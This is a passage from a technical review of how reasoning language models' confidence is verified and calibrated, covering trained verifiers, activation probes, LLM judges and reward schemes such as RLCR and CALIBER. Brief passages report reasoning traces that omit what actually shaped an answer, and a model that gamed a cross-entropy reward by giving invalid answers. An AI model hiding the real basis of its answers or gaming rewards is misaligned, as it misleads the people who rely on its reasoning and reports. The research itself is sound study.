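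Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to give graded scores. Their Explanatory Verifier, also based on Qwen3-8B, reads a question and two proposed solutions, reasons about both, and rates each from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). The training data for mathematics came from 628 questions, with 3,634 pairs of solutions. For a rating v and a label y (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the reward is

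p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v

reward = y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂),

added up over the two solutions. This is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, except that p̂ can't go below 0.1 or above 0.9. The limits keep the penalty for a confident mistake from becoming enormous and disrupting training. A rating of 10 costs 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, while a rating of 5 costs 0.69 either way.

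The limits also affect what the ratings mean. If a solution has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when p̂ = p, which means

v = (p − 0.1) / 0.08, for p between 0.1 and 0.9.

A solution with a 70% chance of being right should therefore get a rating of 7.5. Dividing the rating by 10 would give 0.75 instead of 0.7, and would give 1 for every probability from 0.9 upwards. The formula for p̂ gives the better confidence score, though its maximum is 0.9.

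Before training, the verifier rated almost everything highly. Afterwards, its ratings for right and wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems were much further apart and varied less. It also learned to identify pairs in which both solutions were wrong, even when they gave the same wrong answer, which a majority vote would accept. Training on programming problems initially pushed the ratings towards 5, the safest rating when the verifier can't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. To counter this, the researchers allowed longer reasoning and removed the hardest problems.

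Garg and colleagues call the ratings calibrated, but their main evidence is that the ratings separate right solutions from wrong ones, not ECE or AUROC. They also removed each solution's hidden reasoning so that two solutions would fit in the prompt, which means the Explanatory Verifier reads only the final write-up.

### Training on long traces

Most of the responses in Xiao and colleagues' study were short as well. The exam responses averaged 198 tokens and the trivia responses 70, although some mathematics responses exceeded 1,000. A reasoning model's trace on a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens, including abandoned attempts and corrections. Training probably improves calibration on these long traces too, since the improvement depends on labels and a proper loss. It is less clear whether a verifier would gain as much from reading a long trace as it did from a short explanation.

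Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, trained verifiers on long mathematics traces. Each verifier is a set of extra weights added to one reasoning model and active only during checking. A special token switches the weights on, and the verifier then uses the internal values the model has already stored for the whole trace instead of processing the text again. It can give a score at any point in the trace.

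The only labels were for final answers, so the researchers made up targets for the earlier positions. For position t in a trace of length T,

target = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t/T.

The training target starts at 0.5 and moves steadily towards 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Halfway through a trace that ends in a right answer, the target is 0.75, even if the problem was so easy that success was certain. Scores from the middle of a trace are therefore not probabilities of success. The target matches the outcome only near the end, and Zhuang and colleagues averaged the scores over the last 100 tokens.

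They tested the scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. The reasoning model wrote 128 traces for each problem, and a program discarded the half with the lowest scores. The final answer was chosen by a vote among the remaining traces, with higher-scoring traces counting for more. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in each year's exam.

| Source of the scores | Qwen3-4B: 2024 / 2025 | DAPO-Qwen-32B: 2024 / 2025 |
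|---|---|---|
| None (simple majority) | 75.4 / 66.5 | 66.7 / 41.8 |
| Same model asked if the answer is correct, untrained | 79.1 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B, a step-level verifier | 78.2 / 63.5 | 67.5 / 46.8 |
| One-Token Verification | 83.3 / 69.3 | 70.8 / 49.6 |

The verifier trained on the model's own long traces did best in every case. The ready-made step-level verifier did better than the untrained judge on both exams for one model and worse on both for the other. A verifier trained on different material can thus lose its advantage over the untrained judge when the traces change. The differences are modest, though. Each exam has only 30 problems, so a gain of 8 points amounts to between two and three problems.

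These results come from weighting votes within a problem, and they don't show whether a trace with a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time. Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that it is. When Zhuang and colleagues used One-Token Verification to pick the single highest-scoring trace instead of taking a vote, Qwen3-4B solved 73.4% and 53.9% of the problems, fewer than with a simple majority vote. The highest of 128 scores is especially likely to be an overestimate, so a verifier can be useful on average and still be unreliable at its highest scores.

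Some verifiers for reasoning traces don't output the probability that an answer is right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a model to produce the reasoning from a question and an answer. The verifier's score is the average log-probability of the trace's tokens given the answer, which should be higher when the answer is right. Like semantic entropy, this score needs recalibration to become a confidence score.

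## Do a model's internal activations reveal errors that its text does not?

A small classifier trained on a model's internal activations often predicts whether an answer is right better than the model's stated confidence does. It is much less clear whether the activations contain information that a trained reader couldn't get from the question and the trace. Most studies compared their classifiers with weak readers, and the classifiers partly detect that a question is hard.

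### How a probe is trained

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. This list depends on all the text up to that token, including the question. A probe takes a hidden state h as its input and gives a probability. The simplest kind is a logistic regression:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged.

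Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the answers that a reasoning model reaches along the way. Such a model often arrives at an answer, writes "wait" and tries again, so one trace can contain several intermediate answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program cuts each trace where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signal a new line of reasoning.
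2. A second language model finds the answer in each piece and labels it right or wrong, using the answer key.
3. The program records the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece.
4. The researchers fit a small classifier to predict the label. Logistic regression was often enough.

On most datasets, the majority of intermediate answers were right, so the researchers gave right answers less weight in the cross-entropy loss. This changes which score the loss rewards. If right answers count k times as much as wrong ones, the best score for an answer with a true probability p is

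q = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.75 and k = 1/3, the best score is 0.5, so a weighted probe can rank answers well and still be badly underconfident. Zhang and colleagues tried several weights, and their probes' probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, with an ECE between 0.01 and 0.14 across six reasoning models and four datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles to above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME.

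The probes worked less well on unfamiliar problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH competition problems had an ECE of 0.04 on GSM8K but 0.28 on the harder AIME problems, where its AUROC was 0.76. A probe trained on the logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.74 on MATH, compared with 0.84 for one trained on MATH.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues used the probe to end the reasoning as soon as an intermediate answer scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the 8-billion-parameter model used 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to 5 points less accurate than using the probe, for a similar reduction in tokens.

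The probe could also predict whether an answer was correct before the model had written it. One-tenth of the way through the passage leading to an answer, 65% of its predictions were right, and by the end 79% were right. However, about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have done almost as well as the probe at its best. The AUROC is better evidence that the probe learned something.

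Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information. The savings from stopping early show that much of the later reasoning was unnecessary, but they don't establish that the information was available only in the activations. A verifier trained to read the text might have identified the same stopping points, though with more computation.

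### An AUROC of 0.95 against 0.59

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, detects its own errors but still expresses confidence in its wrong solutions. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict whether a solution was correct from the model's hidden states at the end of it, using solutions to 100 mathematics problems. On 200 other problems, this probe had an AUROC of 0.95, while a classifier of the surface text had 0.59. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong solutions and 4.87 on right ones.

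The two AUROCs aren't comparable, because the text classifier saw only the first step of each solution. A probe on the hidden state after that same step had an AUROC of 0.787, so the fair difference is 0.20. The 0.95 is uncertain, because a smaller test in the same paper gave 0.80 for a probe at the end of the solution. Stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.674, was also more useful than the average confidence levels suggest.

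Results for other models were mostly weaker. On new problems, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models, including 0.85 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, the paper reports 0.977, but that figure comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, which the researchers also used to choose the layer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on new problems. The 72-billion-parameter model also solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3-billion-parameter one. This is implausible and suggests that something other than mathematical ability determined some of the labels, such as answers being cut off too early, which a probe could easily detect.

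Much of the probe's success probably came from recognising hard problems. To test this, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's scores for the two groups differed by 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 by the formula used earlier for untrained judges. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe rated wrong solutions as more likely to be correct than right ones, on average, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

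An AUROC of 0.65 within a problem helps little in choosing between solutions. Using the probe to pick one of 12 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. Shifting the activations away from the direction the probe associates with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 points.

### Is a word-frequency classifier a fair reader?

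The text classifier in this experiment used word frequencies, giving more weight to words that are rare in other solutions. It ignores word order and can't do arithmetic, so it can't detect that "3 × 5 = 16" is false. The AUROC of 0.59 therefore shows only that the vocabulary of the first step weakly predicts the outcome. A language model trained to read solutions might still find errors in the same text.

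The classifier's input also left out the question, while the hidden state after the first step reflects both the question and the step. That could explain much of the gap, since Xiao and colleagues' trained verifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 on exam answers from the question alone. A fair test would train a verifier on the question and the first step, using the same labels as the probe.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, for ordinary generated answers, a simple predictor using ten features of the visible text judged correctness at least as well as probes did. The paper also uses a task designed to rule out clues in the text, in which an ant follows a series of moves on a grid and the model receives a proposed final position. A control that used only the proposed position had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On short paths, a probe reached 0.70, compared with 0.59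 for the model's own output. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. So activations can contain information that the output doesn't, but the amount here was modest.

### Comparing the start and end of a trace

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, used a method so simple that it has no weights to train. It subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, in every layer:

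Δ = h_end − h_start

CLUE computes two averages of Δ, one over 10,000 traces with right answers and one over 10,000 with wrong answers. It accepts a new answer if the Δ of its trace is closer to the average for right answers. The researchers call CLUE training-free, but it needs those 20,000 labelled traces, so it isn't untrained in the way that confidence judges are.

The table compares the percentage of correct verdicts from CLUE and from GPT-4o, used as an untrained judge, on AIME answers from two small reasoning models. "Constant verdict" is the accuracy of calling every answer right or every answer wrong, whichever is higher.

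| Answers judged | Constant verdict | CLUE | GPT-4o, no trace | GPT-4o, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2024 exam | 55.0 | 80.9 | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2025 exam | 65.0 | 85.2 | 59.2 | 47.1 |
| Polaris-4B, 2024 exam | 79.2 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 64.3 |
| Polaris-4B, 2025 exam | 75.4 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

CLUE did very well on Nemotron's answers, but on Polaris's it did only slightly better than always giving the same verdict. It rejected 51% of Polaris's wrong 2024 answers, while GPT-4o rejected 63% without seeing the trace. Showing GPT-4o the trace made its judgments worse in every case, as it did for many of the untrained judges described earlier. But GPT-4o is an old chat model, and a current reasoning model would be a stronger baseline.

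CLUE also helped to choose among 64 answers to each problem. For Nemotron on the 2024 exam, a vote among the 16 answers that CLUE ranked highest solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%), compared with 17 (56.7%) for a vote among all 64. Outside mathematics, CLUE's verdicts were right about 60% of the time.

### Scoring individual steps

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a larger probe, with just under 10 million parameters, to find wrong steps. It combines the hidden states from every layer for every token in a step. The labels came from a language model, either DeepSeek-R1 or the answering model itself, which saw the correct answer and marked each step of about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems.

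The researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the probe flags. Random flagging would score about the same as the share of steps that are wrong, so the first row of the table is the baseline. The results are for Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning turned off.

| Detector | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
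|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| P(True), untrained | 0.132 | 0.404 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a step-level verifier | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| ReProbe | 0.498 | 0.667 |

ReProbe nearly matched a text-reading verifier hundreds of times its size on mathematics and did better on unfamiliar subjects. P(True) was almost useless for judging mathematical steps. ReProbe did less well against the verifier on long reasoning traces. With Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, the verifier led on mathematics by 0.748 to 0.631, and ReProbe led outside mathematics by only 0.558 to 0.532.

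Combining activation-based and text-based scores usually helped. On MATH, adding ReProbe's score to that of another step-level verifier raised the result from 0.586 to 0.613, so the activations contained information that this verifier didn't get from the text. A verifier trained on Qwen3-8B's own solutions might have gotten more from the text, but Ni and colleagues didn't test one.

One-Token Verification, described in the previous section, goes beyond an ordinary probe. A probe on the final hidden state receives only a summary of the trace, while One-Token Verification can use the numbers that every layer has stored for every earlier token. In the layers that Zhuang and colleagues modified, an input x gives the output

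z = (W + m·RS)x.

W contains the original weights, and R and S are small trained matrices. The switch m is 1 for the special token that triggers checking and 0 otherwise.

This method gave more accurate votes than a plain probe trained on the same traces. But its extra weights are trained to interpret the stored trace, which makes it partly a trained reader, so its success is weaker evidence that the original activations already contained a verdict.

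Zhuang and colleagues also used the scores to stop weak traces early. They started with 128 traces and discarded the lower-scoring half after every 300 tokens, which cut the total text by nearly 90%. With this method, Qwen3-4B solved 67.0% and 49.0% of the problems in the two AIME exams, well below its results with a majority vote among complete traces.

### Probes on judges

When a language model acts as a judge, a probe can estimate whether its verdict is right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of a judge's output, using the Brier score as the loss. The judges reasoned about two responses and picked one as better. The training data came from PPE, a collection of labelled comparisons, and the researchers also tested the probes on JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench.

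| Judge | PPE, objective tasks: ECE, stated / probe | JudgeBench: ECE, stated / probe | JudgeBench: AUROC, stated / probe | RewardBench: ECE, stated / probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.131 / 0.025 | 0.145 / 0.077 | 0.580 / 0.581 | 0.045 / 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 / 0.028 | 0.107 / 0.059 | 0.692 / 0.712 | 0.027 / 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 70B, trained as a judge | 0.074 / 0.018 | 0.155 / 0.074 | 0.620 / 0.632 | 0.078 / 0.140 |

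The probes greatly improved calibration on PPE and JudgeBench but hardly changed the ranking. Recalibrating the judges' stated confidence with the same labels might have achieved much of the calibration gain, but the comparison doesn't include that. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probes were underconfident and had a higher ECE than stated confidence.

Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, noticed that a probe on a judge can learn the wrong thing. If a judge makes most of its mistakes when it says "pass", a probe may learn to detect "pass" verdicts instead of errors. VERA avoids this by treating each verdict c separately:

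v_c = (average h when verdict c is right) − (average h when verdict c is wrong)

score = cosine of the angle between h and v_c

On a private auditing task, separating the verdicts raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.671 to 0.812. The score isn't a probability, so the researchers convert it to one with Platt scaling, separately for each verdict.

VERA uses the hidden state just before the judge gives a one-word verdict, so no reasoning trace is involved. On MT-Bench-HJ, a set of human preferences between chat responses, it had an AUROC of 0.710 with Qwen3-8B as the judge, compared with 0.636 for the probability of the verdict token and 0.572 for stated confidence. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on labelled judgments, the AUROC was 0.732 for the token probability and 0.726 for VERA. The activations were useful mainly before this fine-tuning, which seems to have made the same information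 available in the output.

### Forecasts and mathematics

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a reasoning model trained to predict news events from a set of articles. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. A probe on its activations had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so recalibrating the stated probability could have achieved most of the probe's improvement.

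Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, also had AUROCs of about 0.76, so the reasoning added almost nothing to the ranking in forecasting. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning in a larger version of the model, it stated nearly the same confidence (a rank correlation of 0.90). Reasoning brought large gains on trivia and mathematics, as described earlier. It may add less in forecasting because the answer to a forecasting question depends mostly on what the articles contain.

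The evidence that activations can improve ranking was better for other models. On GLM-4.5-Air's forecasts, a probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. On competition mathematics, a probe on Qwen3-8B reached 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best other score, which was based on token probabilities. With a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe still ranked answers better (0.929 against 0.865), but recalibrated stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143).

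### Do models have private knowledge of their errors?

These results don't contradict Xiao and colleagues' finding that models predicted their own correctness no better than other models did. That study tested "yes" or "no" answers, not activations. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the information it uses is private to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes public from private information in a hidden state. Public information, such as the subject of the question, is available to any model that processes the same text. Private information, such as whether the model recalled a fact, exists only in the answering model. The paper tests for private information by comparing how well a model's correctness can be predicted from its own hidden states and from another model's. If both work equally well, the useful information was public.

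Several findings suggest that much of the information about errors in a model's activations is also available from its text. Liang and colleagues fed one model's traces into another and applied CLUE to the second model's activations. With Nemotron-1.5B as the second model, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 from 76.7% to 80.0%. That is only one more problem out of 30, but it shows that a verifier can use activations from a model that didn't write the trace. Zollo and colleagues' estimator worked nearly as well with another model's embeddings. Podolak and Verma found that a second model could detect errors from the trace about as well as the first model's stated confidence did.

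Activations are more likely to hold information that the text lacks when the model writes no reasoning, as in the ant puzzle. When a model does write out its reasoning, a reader can see more of what it computed. None of the studies described here trained a strong text reader and a probe on the same long traces with the same labels, so the size of any advantage the probe still has is unknown.

### What a trace can leave out

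A reader can assess only the reasoning the model wrote down, which may omit something that influenced the answer. Yuan and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 as evidence. Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant cues in a prompt could steer a model's explanations, and Lanham and colleagues found that altering the steps of a model's written reasoning often left the answer unchanged.

Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from forecasting prompts. In 460 cases, the forecast probability changed by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning trace changed no more than it normally does between repeated runs. The researchers averaged each probability over only three runs, so some of these shifts may be noise. They also compared traces by overlap in wording, which could miss small changes that mattered.

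The model's text disclosed its use of false evidence much more often. When the researchers added a misleading article, the model adopted the article's claim and mentioned the article on 81.2% of questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5%.

Across both experiments, changes in a probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast. Changes in the trace had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with changes in the forecast, but that figure covers just the removed articles, so the two aren't quite comparable. In the 107 cases where the trace hardly changed, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time.

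An omission from the trace matters less when the verifier can solve the problem itself than when the answer depends on a judgment about evidence. In the second case, the trace can contain a sensible argument that didn't determine the forecast. Giving the verifier the full prompt, including the articles, lets it assess the evidence itself.

Many users can't see the full trace. OpenAI hides o3-mini's reasoning, and the three commercial models in Pandey and colleagues' tests showed only summaries. A summary may drop the hesitations and abandoned attempts that help a reader spot a doubtful answer. Outsiders generally can't use probes instead, because probes need the model's activations, and companies that hide traces generally don't provide those either. The provider could run a probe itself and return the score with each answer, but customers would then need their own labelled answers to check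 whether the scores were accurate for their questions.

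## Can a model be trained to state calibrated confidence itself?

A model can be trained to state calibrated confidence, at least on questions similar to those in its training. Reinforcement learning can reward the model for stating the right probability as well as for giving the right answer. This greatly improves calibration, with little or no loss of accuracy. The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar subjects, where the trained confidence may reflect how consistently the model answers more than how often it is right.

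### Why ordinary training gives no reason to admit doubt

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 and "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing always has the higher expected reward. The confidence a model states doesn't affect its reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about benchmarks, most of which also favor guessing over admitting uncertainty.

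*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have the same AUROC and the same ECE (1 − 0.63 = 0.37).

### Adding a Brier penalty

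Damani and colleagues' remedy, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = y − (q − y)².

A wrong answer stated with 0.9 confidence scores 0 − 0.9² = −0.81, while one stated with 0.3 confidence scores −0.09. A right answer scores 0.99 at 0.9 confidence and 0.51 at 0.3.

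If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, as with any proper scoring rule, and that expected reward is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If p = 0.3, stating a confidence of 0.3 gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27.

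Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only that penalty, its accuracy fell to zero.

Cross-entropy can cause the same problem even with the reward for correctness, because it penalises accurately stated uncertainty more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states 0.6, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, whereas a nonsense answer with zero confidence gets 0. In a toy task of predicting the next draw from five options, a model trained with cross-entropy learned to give an invalid answer almost every time, which gave it a perfect ECE but zero accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score kept making predictions and got 34% right. On HotpotQA, the cross-entropy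 version didn't collapse into giving invalid answers and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

### Effects inside and outside the training domain

Under RLCR, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong, then a numerical confidence. For the HotpotQA training, Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so low confidence was often justified. They also trained a version on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training and with a separate verifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with cross-entropy on answers from the model that received ordinary training.

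| Training data and method | Same domain: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | Other subjects: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward plus verifier | 63.0% / 0.66 / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.58 / 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% / 0.47 / 0.26 | 52.5% / 0.52 / 0.49 |
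| Mathematics, ordinary reward plus verifier | 72.9% / 0.78 / 0.10 | 52.5% / 0.55 / 0.33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% / 0.67 / 0.10 | 50.9% / 0.60 / 0.25 |

RLCR barely changed accuracy in the training domain and nearly eliminated the calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA. The AUROC also rose, so the model didn't just lower its confidence in everything. On other subjects, the average ECE roughly halved but stayed above 0.2. The model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where only 12% of its answers were right.

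Another test added up the confidence the model gave to different answers to the same question. The total should be at most 1, because only one answer can be right. It was about 1 on HotpotQA but more than 1 on unfamiliar subjects, so the model was still overconfident there.

The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

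The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B, a newer model that had already been trained to reason. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with ordinary training. Its AUROC with RLCR was only 0.58.

### Models that almost never state low confidence

The result may be weaker partly because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models, including Qwen3-8B, stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong.

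Suppose the model chooses among a fixed list of confidence values. Let πᵢ be the probability that it states value i, uᵢ the expected reward for doing so, and J the average expected reward. The training signal for value i is then

πᵢ (uᵢ − J).

If the model states a confidence of 0.3 only once in a thousand responses, the training signal towards 0.3 is a thousandth of the difference in reward. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of problems, than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

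Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program replaces the confidence in each response with

target = ½ × (share of the 50 answers that are right) + ½ × y.

If 10 of the 50 answers are right, the share is 0.2, so each right answer gets a target of 0.6 and each wrong one gets 0.1. The average target is still 0.2. Most raw targets (61%) are exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers take the same number of examples for every target value. The model learns to state the target confidence on all responses but to imitate the reasoning of only the right ones.

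| Qwen3-8B with | Mathematics: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | Other subjects: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% / 0.719 / 0.344 | 45.4% / 0.657 / 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% / 0.799 / 0.142 | 46.4% / 0.612 / 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% / 0.824 / 0.145 | 44.0% / 0.694 / 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% / 0.863 / 0.086 | 45.7% / 0.713 / 0.182 |

The combination was best on nearly every measure. CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods, in mathematics and in other subjects. Used alone, CalibSFT made the ranking worse outside mathematics, so it is better as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a replacement for it.

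Wang, Luo and colleagues say the extra fine-tuning takes little compute, at about 9 GPU-hours compared with 127 for RLCR. But generating the 50 answers per question takes another 147 GPU-hours, which more than doubles the total compute for a single training run. Several runs can share these answers, and a version with 10 answers per question needs only about 32 GPU-hours to generate them.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

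CALIBER, developed at Cohere by Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model states how likely it is to solve the problem, and after answering, it states how likely its answer is to be right.

For each problem, the model makes several attempts. If 3 of 10 succeed, the target for the earlier confidence is 0.3 in all ten attempts. The target for the later confidence is 1 in the three successful attempts and 0 in the others. The reward includes a point for a right answer and a squared-error penalty for each confidence.

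Finlay and colleagues had to train the earlier confidence on its own first. Its target is the same for every attempt at a problem, so its reward varied little and had almost no influence on training when combined with the other rewards. Without this separate training, the model used only a handful of confidence values and never went back to using more.

The next table compares the ECE of the later confidence with that of RLCR under the same conditions. The training data were mathematics problems.

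| Test set | 7B model: RLCR / CALIBER | 30B model: RLCR / CALIBER |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.092 / 0.028 | 0.029 / 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.149 / 0.093 | 0.130 / 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 / 0.082 | 0.144 / 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 / 0.296 | 0.437 / 0.399 |

CALIBER was better calibrated in all eight cases but had the higher AUROC in only five. The mathematics figures are probably somewhat too good for both methods, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

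To check whether the targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, training the earlier confidence on the correctness of the single answer and the later one on the success rate. For the 7B model, the swap made little difference in mathematics (an ECE of 0.024 after the swap, against 0.028 for CALIBER) but raised the ECE on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529. CALIBER had the lower ECE on all three unfamiliar sets with both models. For the 30B model, the targets may not explain the whole difference, because the swapped version had 400 steps of preliminary training and CALIBER had 100.

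In theory, the swap should harm the later confidence more than the earlier one. Single outcomes average out to the success rate, so the model learns the same earlier confidence from either target, although single outcomes are noisier. But training the later confidence on the success rate gives right and wrong answers to the same problem the same target, which discourages the model from using what it learned while solving the problem.

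The 7B CALIBER model did use some of that information. On unfamiliar subjects, its confidence rose an average of 5 points from the first report to the second when the answer was right and fell an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### Is the signal already in the model?

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue that training mostly teaches a model to express a signal it already has, rather than to detect its errors. Their reward for a stated confidence q is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward in another form, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q².

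On factual questions, the training lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy hardly changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.358, the accuracy after training, would have scored 0.230, so the trained confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then compared the model's hidden states before and after training, at the point where it writes its confidence. The two sets of states scored close to 1 in every layer on a measure of how similarly they are arranged, where 1 means identical. The researchers also translated the hidden states into the digits the model was about to write. Before training, both right and wrong answers led mostly to high digits, but after training, doubtful answers led to low ones.

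This fits the idea that training mainly connects an existing signal to the output. But similar hidden states don't prove that the original ones contained enough information to identify errors. A direct test would be to train a probe on the original model. Damani and colleagues trained one on the last layer of their ordinarily trained model. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.55, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, but the two were nearly equal in mathematics (0.65 and 0.67). The information missing on HotpotQA could be in other layers, or RLCR's written analysis could have produced it.

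Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning when it was unsure of a fact. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Writing the marker therefore gives a higher average score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Unlike a stated probability, the marker only indicates whether the model puts its chance above or below that threshold, but it appears early enough for a program to look up the missing fact. Training the model to write the marker changed its later layers much more than the confidence training did.

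### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) is the most detailed study of what such training teaches. The researchers trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models did this before answering and wrote out no reasoning. A small set of extra weights and a linear probe produced the prediction, so the models did not state it in words.

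For each question, the training target was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Yax and colleagues also calculated the consistency of the model's answer:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

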